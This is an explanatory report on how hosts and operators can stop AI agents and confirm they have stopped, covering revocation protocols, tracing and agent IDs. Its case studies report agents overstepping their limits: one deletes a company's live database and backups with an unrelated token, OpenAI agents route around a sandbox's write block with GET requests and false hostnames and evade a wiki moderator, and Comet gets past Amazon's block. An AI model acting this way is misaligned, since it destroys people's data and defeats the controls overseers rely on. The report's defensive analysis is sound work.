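The cloud company that rents the retailer its machine has less selective controls. It can shut down the machine, cut its network connection or close the retailer's account. Shutting down the machine ends the agent's loop if the framework runs there. Cutting the connection leaves the loop running but stops its tool calls from leaving the machine.

The agent may also restart after the cloud company shuts down its machine. Many businesses use software that starts a replacement whenever a machine fails, and that software can't distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a breakdown. If the framework saves the agent's progress, the replacement could resume the refunds where the first machine stopped. Closing the retailer's account would prevent this, but it would also shut down everything else the retailer runs there.

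A cloud company may not know which of a customer's programs is the agent. It can usually see how busy a machine is and which addresses it contacts, but encryption hides most of what is sent. Regular traffic to a model provider suggests that some program on the machine uses AI, but a chatbot that only answers questions about delivery times would produce much the same pattern. If the refund agent shares a machine with the retailer's website, shutting down the machine also takes the website offline. Running the agent on its own clearly labelled machine costs little and lets the cloud company shut it down without affecting the website.

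### PocketOS: a host that accepted the call

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. It was also the tool host, because the agent used Railway's programming interface to delete the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

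The agent was doing a routine job in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for the access token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. According to bubbles.town, PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume itself, so a single request deleted both, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

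PocketOS used a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings by hand. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later recovered the data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), the disruption lasted 30 hours, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion of Crane's post. The post drew 4.5 million views. PocketOS apparently couldn't use the disaster backups without Railway's help, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

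Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports his complaints that Railway asked for no confirmation, stored the backups with the data, and issued tokens that worked in both testing and live systems. Railway had also been promoting coding agents to its customers. This is an angry customer's account, and PocketOS also made mistakes. It left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. But only Railway could have given the token narrower permissions or refused the deletion request.

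Asking for confirmation might not have been enough, because the agent could have confirmed the deletion itself unless Railway had asked a person another way, such as by emailing the account's owner. A token actually limited to domains would have stopped the agent. Delaying the deletion looks like the best general protection, because it works even when the token is genuine and the customer has asked for the wrong thing. If Railway had hidden the volume for two days before erasing it, PocketOS could have recovered it in minutes. But Railway would have had to store unwanted data for those two days, and customers legally required to erase data quickly would need a way to bypass the delay.

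Nobody at PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic could have interrupted this agent in nine seconds.

### A small wiki that could only delete

Helmut Leitner hosts DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, from Graz, Austria. For 25 years anyone could edit it, though people had made only about 20 edits in the past decade. On 24 May 2026 AI agents began posting there. Most of what the public knows about them comes from collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report that a group of independent researchers published on 4 September. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints a later statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that its agents "wrote to several internet sites".

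OpenAI had given the agents timed research questions, such as looking up wages in US census data. The agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, so their sandbox allowed GET requests, which browsers normally use to fetch a page, and blocked POST requests, which normally submit a form. DseWiki's old software treated the two alike, so an agent could save a page by requesting a web address that contained the instruction to save it.

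The agents had a good reason to leave answers on the wiki, because later groups received the same questions as earlier ones, sometimes with only 13 seconds to answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*). They also shared ways around their restrictions. The sandbox's network filter ignored addresses with a certain ending, and on 20 June an agent explained how to give a blocked site a false name with that ending. Fourteen minutes later, another agent reported that this had worked.

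A DseWiki moderator first noticed the agents' posts on 2 June and spent part of every evening deleting them by hand. After activity jumped on 16 June, the moderator was removing about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. The agents replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and each time somebody restored it. On 19 June an agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". In all, the agents made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki.

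The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The wiki had received its first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI on 21 June, and the researchers infer that OpenAI stepped in. That seems likely, although they could see only the wiki's records. The moderator needed another five weeks to clean up, according to Business Today (2026), and spent tens of hours on it.

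Deleting pages was one of the wiki's weakest options, because it came after the commit point and the agents could write faster than a person could delete. Blocking addresses would probably have worked better. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that about 98.5% of the suspected edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A busy shop could hardly refuse everyone who connects from Azure, but a wiki with two human edits a year could have done so and lost almost nothing. The block would still have missed some edits, since the agents also used machines at other cloud companies and Tor, a network that hides a user's address.

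Microsoft hosted those machines and could have cut them off. It would have had little reason to, because they were a customer's computers requesting web pages, as millions of computers on Azure do all day. Even OpenAI's own filter, built for these agents, had let the same requests through.

On 4 September Leitner put editing behind a password, which people can get by asking. A password would have kept the agents out in May, but by September they had been gone for two months. It now mainly protects the wiki from the next group of agents, and the wiki has lost the open editing that had defined it.

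A password in May would not have ended the agents' activity either. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found similar agents on a dozen more websites. Agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, many about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Each of these hosts could have refused the agents while the others remained unaware that agents were using their sites.

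### Amazon and an agent it could not pick out

Amazon had far more money and staff than Leitner, but it also struggled to keep out an agent, because the agent worked through customers' own browsers and logins. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). To Amazon, the assistant's visits can look much like those of a person shopping.

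Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise its AI products to use Amazon's store. Browsers normally send each website a *user-agent string*, a short label that names the software. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Amazon tried a technical block anyway, and Perplexity got past it in August 2025, according to *Amazon Wins Injunction Blocking AI Shopping Agent, Orders Customer Data Deletion*. In November, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

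Amazon argued that a customer can't give permission on its behalf. The customer may share a password with an assistant, but the account sits on Amazon's computers, and Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. In its appeal filing, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). District Judge Maxine Chesney ruled in March 2026 that Amazon had strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). She ordered Perplexity to keep out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data while the case continued. The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal.

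The opposing argument is that the assistant is a tool and its user is the one visiting the store. When a shopper visits Amazon in an ordinary browser, nobody would say that the browser's maker has entered the site too. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order against Perplexity. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary, the court held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the user accesses them with the help of Perplexity's tool. Retail Insight Network reported that the judges also thought an injunction would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back a new technology. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes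 that this was the first federal appeals ruling on how the hacking law applies to AI agents.

The court limited its decision to the facts of the case. It stressed that Comet's assistant can't work wholly independently and relies on its user's direction. An agent that ran on a vendor's servers and bought things with a stored password while its owner slept would be harder to describe as a shopper's tool. The refund agent is closer to that kind of agent than to Comet's assistant.

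The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve the assistant. Amazon can still look for signs of automated shopping, demand proof that a person is present before taking payment, or suspend accounts. But it would have to guess which shoppers are automated, and it would turn away a paying customer each time it wrongly flagged one.

### What refusing cost each host

| | Railway | DseWiki | Amazon |
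|---|---|---|---|
| What the host could do | Limit tokens, delay deletions, restore data | Delete pages, block addresses, require a password | Try to detect the assistant, require extra checks, suspend accounts |
| What it could not do | Prevent the agent from misusing tokens for other services | End the agents' loops or keep them off other sites | Reliably distinguish the assistant from a shopper |
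| What it cost | Urgent recovery work and bad publicity, since it had not refused | Tens of hours of a moderator's time, then open editing | A lawsuit that has so far failed to keep the assistant out |

Railway had the easiest decision of the three. Very few customers want to erase a live database and its backups instantly with a token meant for web domains, so refusing that request would have inconvenienced almost nobody. Leitner could keep agents out only by making access harder for people too. Amazon's decision was harder still, because it wanted to block the agent but keep selling to the customer while both were using the same account at the same time.

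### Whom a platform's veto protects

Critics of a strong veto for platforms can point out that Amazon had business reasons to use one. It earns money from adverts among its search results and offers its own AI shopping assistant. An outside agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle skips the adverts. If a platform can bar any agent, it can bar the ones that serve shoppers best and cite security as the reason, and outsiders can't easily check whether the danger was real.

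Hosts have a case for refusing agents without first proving harm, because they bear much of the burden when other people's agents go wrong. Wikimedia had to handle the traffic and a volunteer had to clean up DseWiki, though neither had chosen to deal with the agents. A host also can't inspect another company's agent, so by the time it could prove harm, it would usually be too late to prevent it. PocketOS, for example, lost its database within seconds.

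The case for letting hosts refuse dangerous actions is strong, but the case for letting them choose whose agents may enter is weaker. A ban on one company's assistant is easy to misuse against a competitor. That is harder to do with a limit on the rate of orders or a delay before a deletion, which applies to every agent. Wikipedia's rule seems a reasonable middle course, since it applies the same disclosure and approval requirements to all bots, whoever makes them, and the volunteers who decide have no competing product to sell.

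The hardest problem is getting agents to identify themselves, which Perplexity declined to do. If shopping agents identified themselves, Amazon could block a malfunctioning one in seconds without affecting human shoppers. But it could also shut out every Perplexity customer on the first day, and as long as that is likely, agent makers have good reason not to identify their agents. They might agree to do so if platforms promised to refuse agents only for published reasons and to apply the same reasons to their own agents. Amazon would give up some control over its store, but it could tell which shoppers were agents.

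## How to tell that every part has stopped

Suppose an employee of the retailer has ended the refund agent's loop, asked the payment company to cancel its outstanding work and revoked the agent's tokens. Another refund can still go out, even after the payment company has acknowledged the cancellation, the identity provider has revoked the tokens and the agent's process no longer appears on the cloud machine.

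The payment company may have accepted a batch of refunds a few minutes earlier and queued it for a separate program to pay. The company's acknowledgement confirms only that it received the cancel request. The program that pays the refunds doesn't check the token again, and it runs on the payment company's machines, so ending the agent's process doesn't stop it.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a general version of this example. Before a shutdown, an agent queues a message and makes a reservation at another company. A remote program can still use them to complete an action after all three reports have come back.

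*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes experiments that produced late effects like this in widely used software. In one, Santos-Grueiro cleared a queue in NATS, which passes messages between programs, while a program was still handling a message it had already received. NATS correctly reported that it had no stored or pending messages, but the program then published its result in all 30 trials. In another, Santos-Grueiro withdrew a permission after Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, had approved a request but before it had saved the result. A new request failed, but the old one went through in all 30 trials.

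The late effects disappeared when the NATS test waited for the program to finish before reporting success, and when Kubernetes rechecked the permission before saving. Santos-Grueiro deliberately paused the work at the worst moment, so the trials show that late effects are possible but not how common they are.

### What can outlive the process

Several things that the refund agent sets up can carry on without it:

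- A queued message, such as the batch of refunds, waits on another company's system.
- A scheduled job, such as an hourly retry of failed refunds, starts whether or not the agent is running.
- A callback is a message that one system sends another when something happens. The payment company might notify the retailer's web server that a refund has gone through, and the server might then email the customer a voucher.
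- A reservation, such as a courier slot, may turn into a firm booking unless somebody releases it.
- A sub-agent that has accepted work from the refund agent has a loop of its own.
- A copied credential may keep working on another company's machine.

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposed extending OAuth so that an issuer could withdraw an agent's tokens in a batch and pass the withdrawal down the chain. The draft expired in October 2026.

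Stopping an agent can also start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. A retailer might have a backup program that approves all waiting refunds if the agent is silent for ten minutes, so that customers don't suffer during an outage. If an employee ended the agent's loop because it was issuing wrongful refunds, the backup program would approve more of them.

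Lu, who works at Australia's national science agency, recommends disabling any such task before stopping the agent. Lu also recommends recording everything an agent starts or delegates, so that a shutdown program can find it. This advice is for test environments, where one organisation controls most of the parts. The retailer can record what its own framework starts but not what the warehouse agent delegates to others.

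### A stop ordered at 10:00

In an example with invented times, an operator at the retailer orders a stop at 10:00. The framework ends the loop at 10:01, after finishing a call in progress. At 10:02 the identity provider revokes the refresh token. Access tokens from the identity provider last an hour, and the payment company checks them without contacting it, so a token issued just before 10:02 works until about 11:02. By 10:03 the payment company and the warehouse agent have acknowledged requests to cancel, but neither has reported whether it stopped anything.

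| Path to a further effect | What ends it | Last possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own refund requests | The loop ends at 10:01 | 10:01 |
| An hourly job that retries failed refunds, next due at 10:30 | It needs a new token for each run and can't get one after 10:02 | None after 10:00 |
| A helper agent at another company, with copies of the agent's tokens | Its last access token expires at 11:02 | 11:02 |
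| A batch of refunds queued at the payment company | The company finishes paying the batch at 10:15 | 10:15 |
| A callback that makes the retailer's web server email vouchers | The server sends the emails a minute after the batch | 10:16 |
| A courier slot that the warehouse agent reserved | The slot becomes a firm booking at 11:30 | 11:30 |

Each path ends at its earliest effective stop. The refund agent's own token may work until 11:02, but this doesn't matter because its loop ended at 10:01. Ending that loop has no effect on the helper agent, which can continue until its token expires. The whole agent has stopped only when the slowest path has, so the retailer has to wait until 11:30, an hour and a half after the order to stop.

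These are the latest possible times. The warehouse agent might have released the courier slot at 10:04, but unless it reports this, the retailer has to assume the slot is still live. The calculation also depends on a complete list of paths. If a developer once gave another program an API key for refunds and forgot about it, that path has no end time.

A published stop time usually covers only one path. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job on the company's research infrastructure. It is also designed to halt the output if the control system fails. This applies only to the first row of the table, so it would not stop a payment queued at another company.

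### Shorter tokens and receipts

Suppose the identity provider issues five-minute access tokens instead, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests. The helper agent now loses access by 10:07, almost an hour earlier. But the whole agent still doesn't stop until 11:30, because the courier slot doesn't depend on the token.

Faster checks would not help with the courier slot either. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a program that sits between agents and the systems they use and checks for withdrawn permissions every five seconds. It began refusing requests an average of 2.6 seconds after a withdrawal, and at most 5.2 seconds after. Such a check at the payment company would cut off the helper agent almost immediately, but the van would still be on its way.

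Suppose the tokens last an hour again, but both hosts give receipts. The warehouse agent reports that it released the courier slot at 10:04. The payment company reports that it dropped the whole batch at 10:05, so there is no callback and the web server sends no vouchers. The helper agent is then the last part to stop, at 11:02. With both receipts and five-minute tokens, the whole agent has stopped by 10:07.

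| Access tokens | Receipts from both hosts | Whole agent stopped by |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | No | 11:30 |
| Five minutes | No | 11:30 |
| One hour | Yes | 11:02 |
| Five minutes | Yes | 10:07 |

Shorter-lived tokens save 55 minutes, but only once the hosts give receipts. The retailer should therefore find out which path is slowest before paying for a faster stop.

A receipt is useful even when it contains bad news. If the payment company reports that it had already paid the whole batch at 10:02, the retailer knows no more payments will come from that queue and which customers it has to contact.

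The payment company can drop more of a batch if its program checks for cancellation more often. *Nexus* (2026) tested such checks with a twelve-step job that wrote a record at each step. The researchers cancelled the job after the third record. When it checked for cancellation before every step, it never wrote any of the other nine records.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an HTTP error does not prove that nothing happened, so an error message can't replace a receipt. If the payment company never kept a record, the retailer can't make up for it by saving more of its own requests.

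### How Zhu and Wang would prove it

The 10:00 calculation predicts when the agent should have stopped. In September 2026 Zhu and Wang proposed a protocol for proving that it has. They aim for *quiescence*, the state in which a withdrawn authority can cause no further effect anywhere, or at least anywhere the protocol covers. The authority might be the returns manager's permission for the agent to issue refunds. The protocol has four main steps:

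1. Retire the authority. A permanent ledger records that the manager's permission has ended. From then on, nobody can issue new credentials or delegate more work under it. The ledger also fixes the list of systems to check and the list of messages already sent between them under the old permission.
2. Make every provider refuse it. Each company marks a point in its own log and refuses any action under the old permission after that point. If it accepted an action earlier and the action was still open when the permission ended, or if it accepted one between that moment and the marked point, it issues a signed receipt.
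3. Account for messages in transit. Each message between companies has a unique number, and the company at the other end must show that it accepted the message, refused it or let it expire. If it accepted the message, it must also account for the work that followed.
4. Combine the evidence. Each company signs a report, and a separate program checks all the reports together.

The second step is necessary because the companies can't all act at once. If the ledger retires the permission at 10:02 and the payment company marks its log at 10:06, a refund request that arrives at 10:04 may still succeed. The receipt ensures that the refund appears in the final account. The companies don't have to agree on the exact time, because each compares events only within its own log.

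The third step is needed because a request can move from one system to another between their reports. For example, the payment company could report an empty queue just before the retailer's queue sends it a refund request, and the retailer could then report that its own queue is empty. Both reports would be correct, but the refund would still go out.

Computer scientists have studied this problem since around 1980 under the name *termination detection*. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (2026) explains that a computation spread over many machines has finished only when every machine is idle and has handled all messages in transit. Zhu and Wang need a different test for agents, because an hourly job is idle for most of the hour but can still issue refunds if its credentials work. A warehouse program may also be busy with tasks unrelated to the returns manager.

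The protocol has three possible results. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete and the old permission can cause no more effects. "Not quiescent" means that the evidence shows something still live, such as an open task or an unanswered message. "Indeterminate" means that some evidence is missing or contradictory, and the rest doesn't prove that work is still live. If one company reports a live refund and another doesn't answer, the result is "not quiescent", because the reported refund is enough to show that work is still live. A timeout never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

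An ordinary dashboard that shows only "stopped" or "running" cannot show "indeterminate". If the payment company hasn't responded, an employee might assume the agent's payment was stopped and pay a waiting customer by hand, so the customer could be paid twice.

### Work that somebody else authorised

The simplest way to make sure that every part has stopped would be to shut down every program the refund agent had ever used, but some of those programs also work for other people. For example, the retailer might have a stock-checking agent that serves both the returns manager and the purchasing manager. Shutting it down because of wrongful refunds would also leave the purchasing manager unable to reorder kettles.

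*VERA* (2026) deals with agents that work across several organisations. It formally requires an agent to stay active when somebody withdraws one chain of authority, if the agent has another valid one.

Leaving the stock checker alone isn't safe either, because it may still be acting on the returns manager's permission. Zhu and Wang therefore require it to switch to the purchasing manager's permission. In a single operation, the system checks that the new permission is current and covers the remaining work, replaces the old permission with it, and issues a receipt. The work can't change during the switch, so nobody can use the purchasing manager's permission to add a refund. A task that needed both managers' approval has to stop, because the purchasing manager's approval alone isn't enough.

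The retailer can then truthfully say that the returns manager's authority has ended everywhere the protocol covers, even though one of the agents that used that authority is still running.

### Seventeen tests

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and ran it through 17 test cases. Each gave the outcome they had specified beforehand. The most informative cases compared three ways of stopping an action that a separate process had already scheduled:

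| What the test did | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Retired the authority, without a refusal point at the receiving system | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the authority and set a refusal point | 0 of 2 |

In the two runs with only a cancellation, the process acknowledged the request before the scheduled action took effect. Retiring the authority prevented new delegation but did not stop the scheduled action, which failed only when the receiving system had a rule to refuse it. The refusal also worked after a restart and when a second program still had information from before the stop.

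Among the other test cases, two with missing evidence came back "indeterminate", while one with an open task and one with an undelivered message came back "not quiescent". Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checking program, whose verdicts matched all 17 results. They then altered the records in 44 ways, recalculating the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering, and the checker rejected every altered version.

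The set of tests is small, and Zhu and Wang designed both the cases and the checker. The "effects" were harmless log entries, and no outside company took part. Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the protocol never wrongly reports "quiescent", but the proof assumes that every company keeps accurate logs and refuses the old permission. The tests can't show that a payment company would do so.

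The protocol also covers only the systems on its list, so a missing system can go unnoticed. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two runs of a simulated payment service, one of which included an extra payment that bypassed the service. The service's reports on the payments that went through it were identical, although the total paid was 200 cents without the extra payment and 300 cents with it. A forgotten API key at the retailer could go unnoticed in the same way, even with a signed report.

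Finally, no one can confirm that every part of an agent has stopped if a company running one of its tools supplies no evidence. Suppose a courier's system offers no list of open bookings, no way to refuse old requests and no final status. From outside, a courier with nothing left to do looks the same as one with a van about to leave. Declaring the agent stopped would be wrong if the van is about to leave, so Zhu and Wang classify both cases as "indeterminate".

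Waiting may not reveal what another company's tool did. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) contrasts such tools with cooperating databases, which follow a shared recovery procedure until they agree on what happened. An outside tool runs no such procedure, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool provides something like a status check or a lasting acknowledgement.

This may make the protocol impractical. A retailer that uses ten outside services needs usable evidence from all ten, and an ordinary MCP call usually produces none once the retailer has cancelled it. Most real shutdowns would probably end as "indeterminate" today. But the retailer would at least know which company's evidence was missing and could ask for it in the next contract. It could also reduce the number of paths, for example by sending every refund through one external gate like Khan's and giving no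 other program a credential for the payment company.

### Which payments went out

A positive result, "quiescent", means that the old permission can cause no new effects. Refunds that the payment company accepted before its refusal point still stand, so the retailer doesn't get that money back.

Nandi and colleagues separate two questions an operator has to answer: whether any more payments can happen, and which ones already have. In their example, a travel company's agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply, so the company pauses the agent. If the payment goes through and only the reply is lost, no more payments can happen, but the company still doesn't know that it has paid.

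Their design sends all payments through one trusted service, which records each payment before permitting it. This means the list of payments to check after a stop is complete. The service then checks each one with the payment provider.

The test used a simulated provider and five simple programs standing in for agents, each run on eight cases. Programs that only retried the payment, or kept rereading the status stored in the service, resolved none of their cases. Programs that made the service query the provider again resolved six of eight, and the other two were still pending at the provider. Retrying never caused a second payment, because the service blocked attempts to send the same one twice.

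Nandi and colleagues cover a single payment provider and leave refunds for later work, so their design would not yet settle the retailer's accounts. But the retailer can use the same approach with any host that offers a status check. It should ask the payment company directly about each refund in the batch, rather than rely on the last status recorded in its own framework. It should leave the affected returns open until it has an answer.

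## What each party can see

A payment company can confirm that a refund went out, but it usually can't tell whether the refund was a mistake, because other companies hold the evidence. A party that doesn't know an action is wrong has no reason to stop it. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer £40 for a kettle that she never sent back. The table shows what each party would see if the retailer ran the framework itself. The *reasoning* is the intermediate text that many models write before they answer.

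| Party | Instruction | Model's reasoning | Tool call | Credential | Effect | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes | Yes | As the model wrote it | No | Only the tool's reply | No |
| Retailer, through its framework | Yes | Sometimes, often as a summary | Yes | Yes | Only the tool's reply | If somebody complains |
| Identity provider | No | No | No | When it issues a token, and sometimes when the agent uses it | No | No |
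| Payment company | No | No | As it arrives | Yes | Yes | Some, such as disputed payments |
| Cloud company | Rarely | Rarely | Usually just the address contacted | Rarely | Only on its own machines | If somebody complains |
| Outsider, such as a website's owner | No | No | Only if it reaches their own site | No | The part that reaches them | Yes |

The model provider has the customer's message and the model's reasoning, but it learns what happened next only from the framework's following request, and a reply of "success" doesn't show whether the kettle was returned. The payment company knows the amount, the token and whether the money moved, but it never receives the customer's message. The July 2026 version of MCP lets every request include the calling program's name (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but the program supplies that name itself. If the refund agent and a stock agent share a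 framework and a token, the payment company may be unable to tell which of them requested the money.

The identity provider records each token it issues, but not each use of a self-contained token. Its log might show one token issued at 9:58 but none of the fifty refunds that followed.

Surapani and colleagues set a standard for combining what each party can see: every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions from end to end.

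### How long the records last

If an accountant at the retailer discovers on 10 November that the agent made wrongful refunds on 1 October, the model provider may no longer have the conversations. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and its Responses API stores responses for at least 30 days by default. The payment company probably keeps its records for much longer, so the retailer could prove that the refunds were paid but not what led the agent to make them.

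Hosted agents leave a longer record, because OpenAI and Anthropic both keep a hosted agent's history until the customer deletes it. A customer who deletes a session to stop an agent can also destroy the best evidence of what the agent did. If there is time, it would be safer to cancel the current turn and save the history before deleting the session.

Some businesses have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies after answering a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists what these agreements cover. A retailer whose own framework calls the payment company can be covered, but Anthropic's MCP connector and hosted agents are not. Moving the tool calls to Anthropic's servers would therefore change who holds the data as well as who can block the calls. Even under these agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its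 safety classifiers and may keep conversations flagged as violations for up to two years.

No provider's retention policy covers the whole chain. OpenAI warns that data it sends to a remote MCP server falls under that server's policy. The payment company may keep an order number for years after OpenAI has deleted the conversation that contained it.

The retailer's best protection is its own record. Many frameworks can produce a *trace*, a timed record of a job in which each step, such as a call to the model or a tool, is a *span*. Deployers often send traces to a monitoring company, which can then see much of what the agent does but cannot stop it. Sentry's *Data Privacy* explains that this monitoring service always receives tool names and running times, and by default also receives prompts, tool arguments and results. SigNoz, a competitor, omits prompts and replies unless the developer turns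 them on.

Recording full traces by default copies customers' names and complaints to another company. But if the default trace is bare, it might show that the refund tool ran for half a second at 10:02 without including the order number that staff need to follow up on the payment. The retailer could keep the order number and the payment company's reference in its own database and leave the chat text out of the trace.

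### One identifier for the whole chain

Even good records are hard to match across companies. If the agent made 300 refunds of £40 in a day, the time and amount may not show which entry in the payment company's log belongs to which conversation.

*Trace Context*, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, gives the whole job one identifier. The retailer's framework creates this long random number when the customer's message arrives and sends it with each request, along with the identifier of the step that made the request. The payment company's server records both and passes the job's identifier to the program that pays the refund. Staff at either company can then search for that number to find every recorded step.

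Several software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) passed trace information between systems before the protocol described how to do it. MCP then documented the names of the three fields that carry this information, and they became part of the July 2026 version. A trace that starts in the retailer's framework can now continue through the payment company's server to whatever that server calls, and a compatible monitoring system can show it as a single tree of steps.

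Support for the identifier was uneven in 2026. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* describes a framework that adds it to outgoing tool calls, and notes that version 2 of the official MCP package underlying the framework does so without extra code. The kit for the Ruby programming language passes the fields through unchanged but leaves the developer to connect them to a monitoring system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. The companies also need common names for what they record about each step. OpenTelemetry, the main open project for such records, has drafted conventions for agents, but in May 2026 they were still in development, with no published date for a stable version (Greptime, 2026).

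The single tree appears only if both companies send their records to the same place. That is easy inside one company, but a payment company is unlikely to open its internal logs to every retailer. An employee of the retailer would more likely quote the number in a support request, and someone at the payment company would look it up. This could still save hours during an incident.

A trace number doesn't prove who sent it, since any program can make one up or copy one. MCP's cancellation methods don't use trace numbers. A payment company could refuse every refund that carries a particular trace number, but it would have to build that control itself.

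### Identifying an agent to a stranger

Trace numbers help companies that already work together, but a website's owner may have no relationship with the company behind an agent and may not know whom to call. The agents that overran DseWiki described themselves as OpenAI's, but the moderator couldn't verify this. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by agents without knowing whose they were, as Perez recounts.

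Existing credentials don't solve this, because they identify an agent in only one place. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a *local identifier*, which picks out an agent within one organisation's systems, from a *global identifier*, which works anywhere on the internet. The ID an agent uses to log in through the retailer's identity provider is local. If the agent misbehaves at a courier and a bank, those companies see different accounts and can't tell that the same agent is responsible.

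One partial solution is for agents to sign their web requests. The agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key, which websites can use to check the signature the agent attaches to each request. A signature is much harder to fake than a browser label. Of the 30 widely used agents surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), with data to the end of 2025, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. If the agents on DseWiki had done so, the moderator could have confirmed in June that they came from OpenAI, and the wiki's software could have refused all their requests without blocking anyone else. The signature identifies the product but doesn't necessarily reveal which user started the agent or which running copy has gone wrong.

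*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one conversation or one running agent, its own ID. The ID would have one part for the system and another for the instance, and could link to other information, such as the company running the agent, its past incidents, and any agents that it created or that created it.

An agent that collects recommendations from many websites might malfunction, flooding forums with spam and overloading other services. Each website could block the agent's account, but the agent could still move on to new sites. If the agent has an ID, each site can also report the fault to the company running it. After several complaints about the same instance, that company can investigate and shut it down. The user may not have noticed anything, particularly if the agent was one of dozens running in the background.

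A similar ID would help when an agent splits a job among sub-agents. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user's agent creates several sub-agents at different AI companies to make scam phone calls. The phone company records the ID of each caller. Investigators then follow the links between IDs back to the original agent, although they might need a warrant to see the companies' logs. They could also trace internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time in this case.

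The scheme has to prevent three kinds of forgery. Encrypted connections stop attackers from altering an ID on its way to the website, and digital signatures stop them from inventing an ID and attributing it to a respected company. To stop them from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the company running the agent has to tie the ID to the agent's particular outputs. If this fails, investigators could blame an innocent user, so Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

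The proposal works best when a company runs the agent for the user. People who run agents on their own machines might lose access to services that require IDs unless they have a simple way to get them. Someone planning fraud could leave the ID off, and a company might ignore the complaints it receives. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents spend money or contact people, and suggest that services slow down agents without IDs rather than shut them out.

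*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) takes the idea further with *identity binding*, which links an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. It compares this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without displaying the owner's name. The paper also suggests separate *agent channels*, such as a dedicated interface or block of internet addresses. If malicious instructions were spreading from agent to agent, a payment company could close the agent channel while people continued to use the website. This would halt much less activity than taking the whole service offline, but it only works if agents use their own channel.

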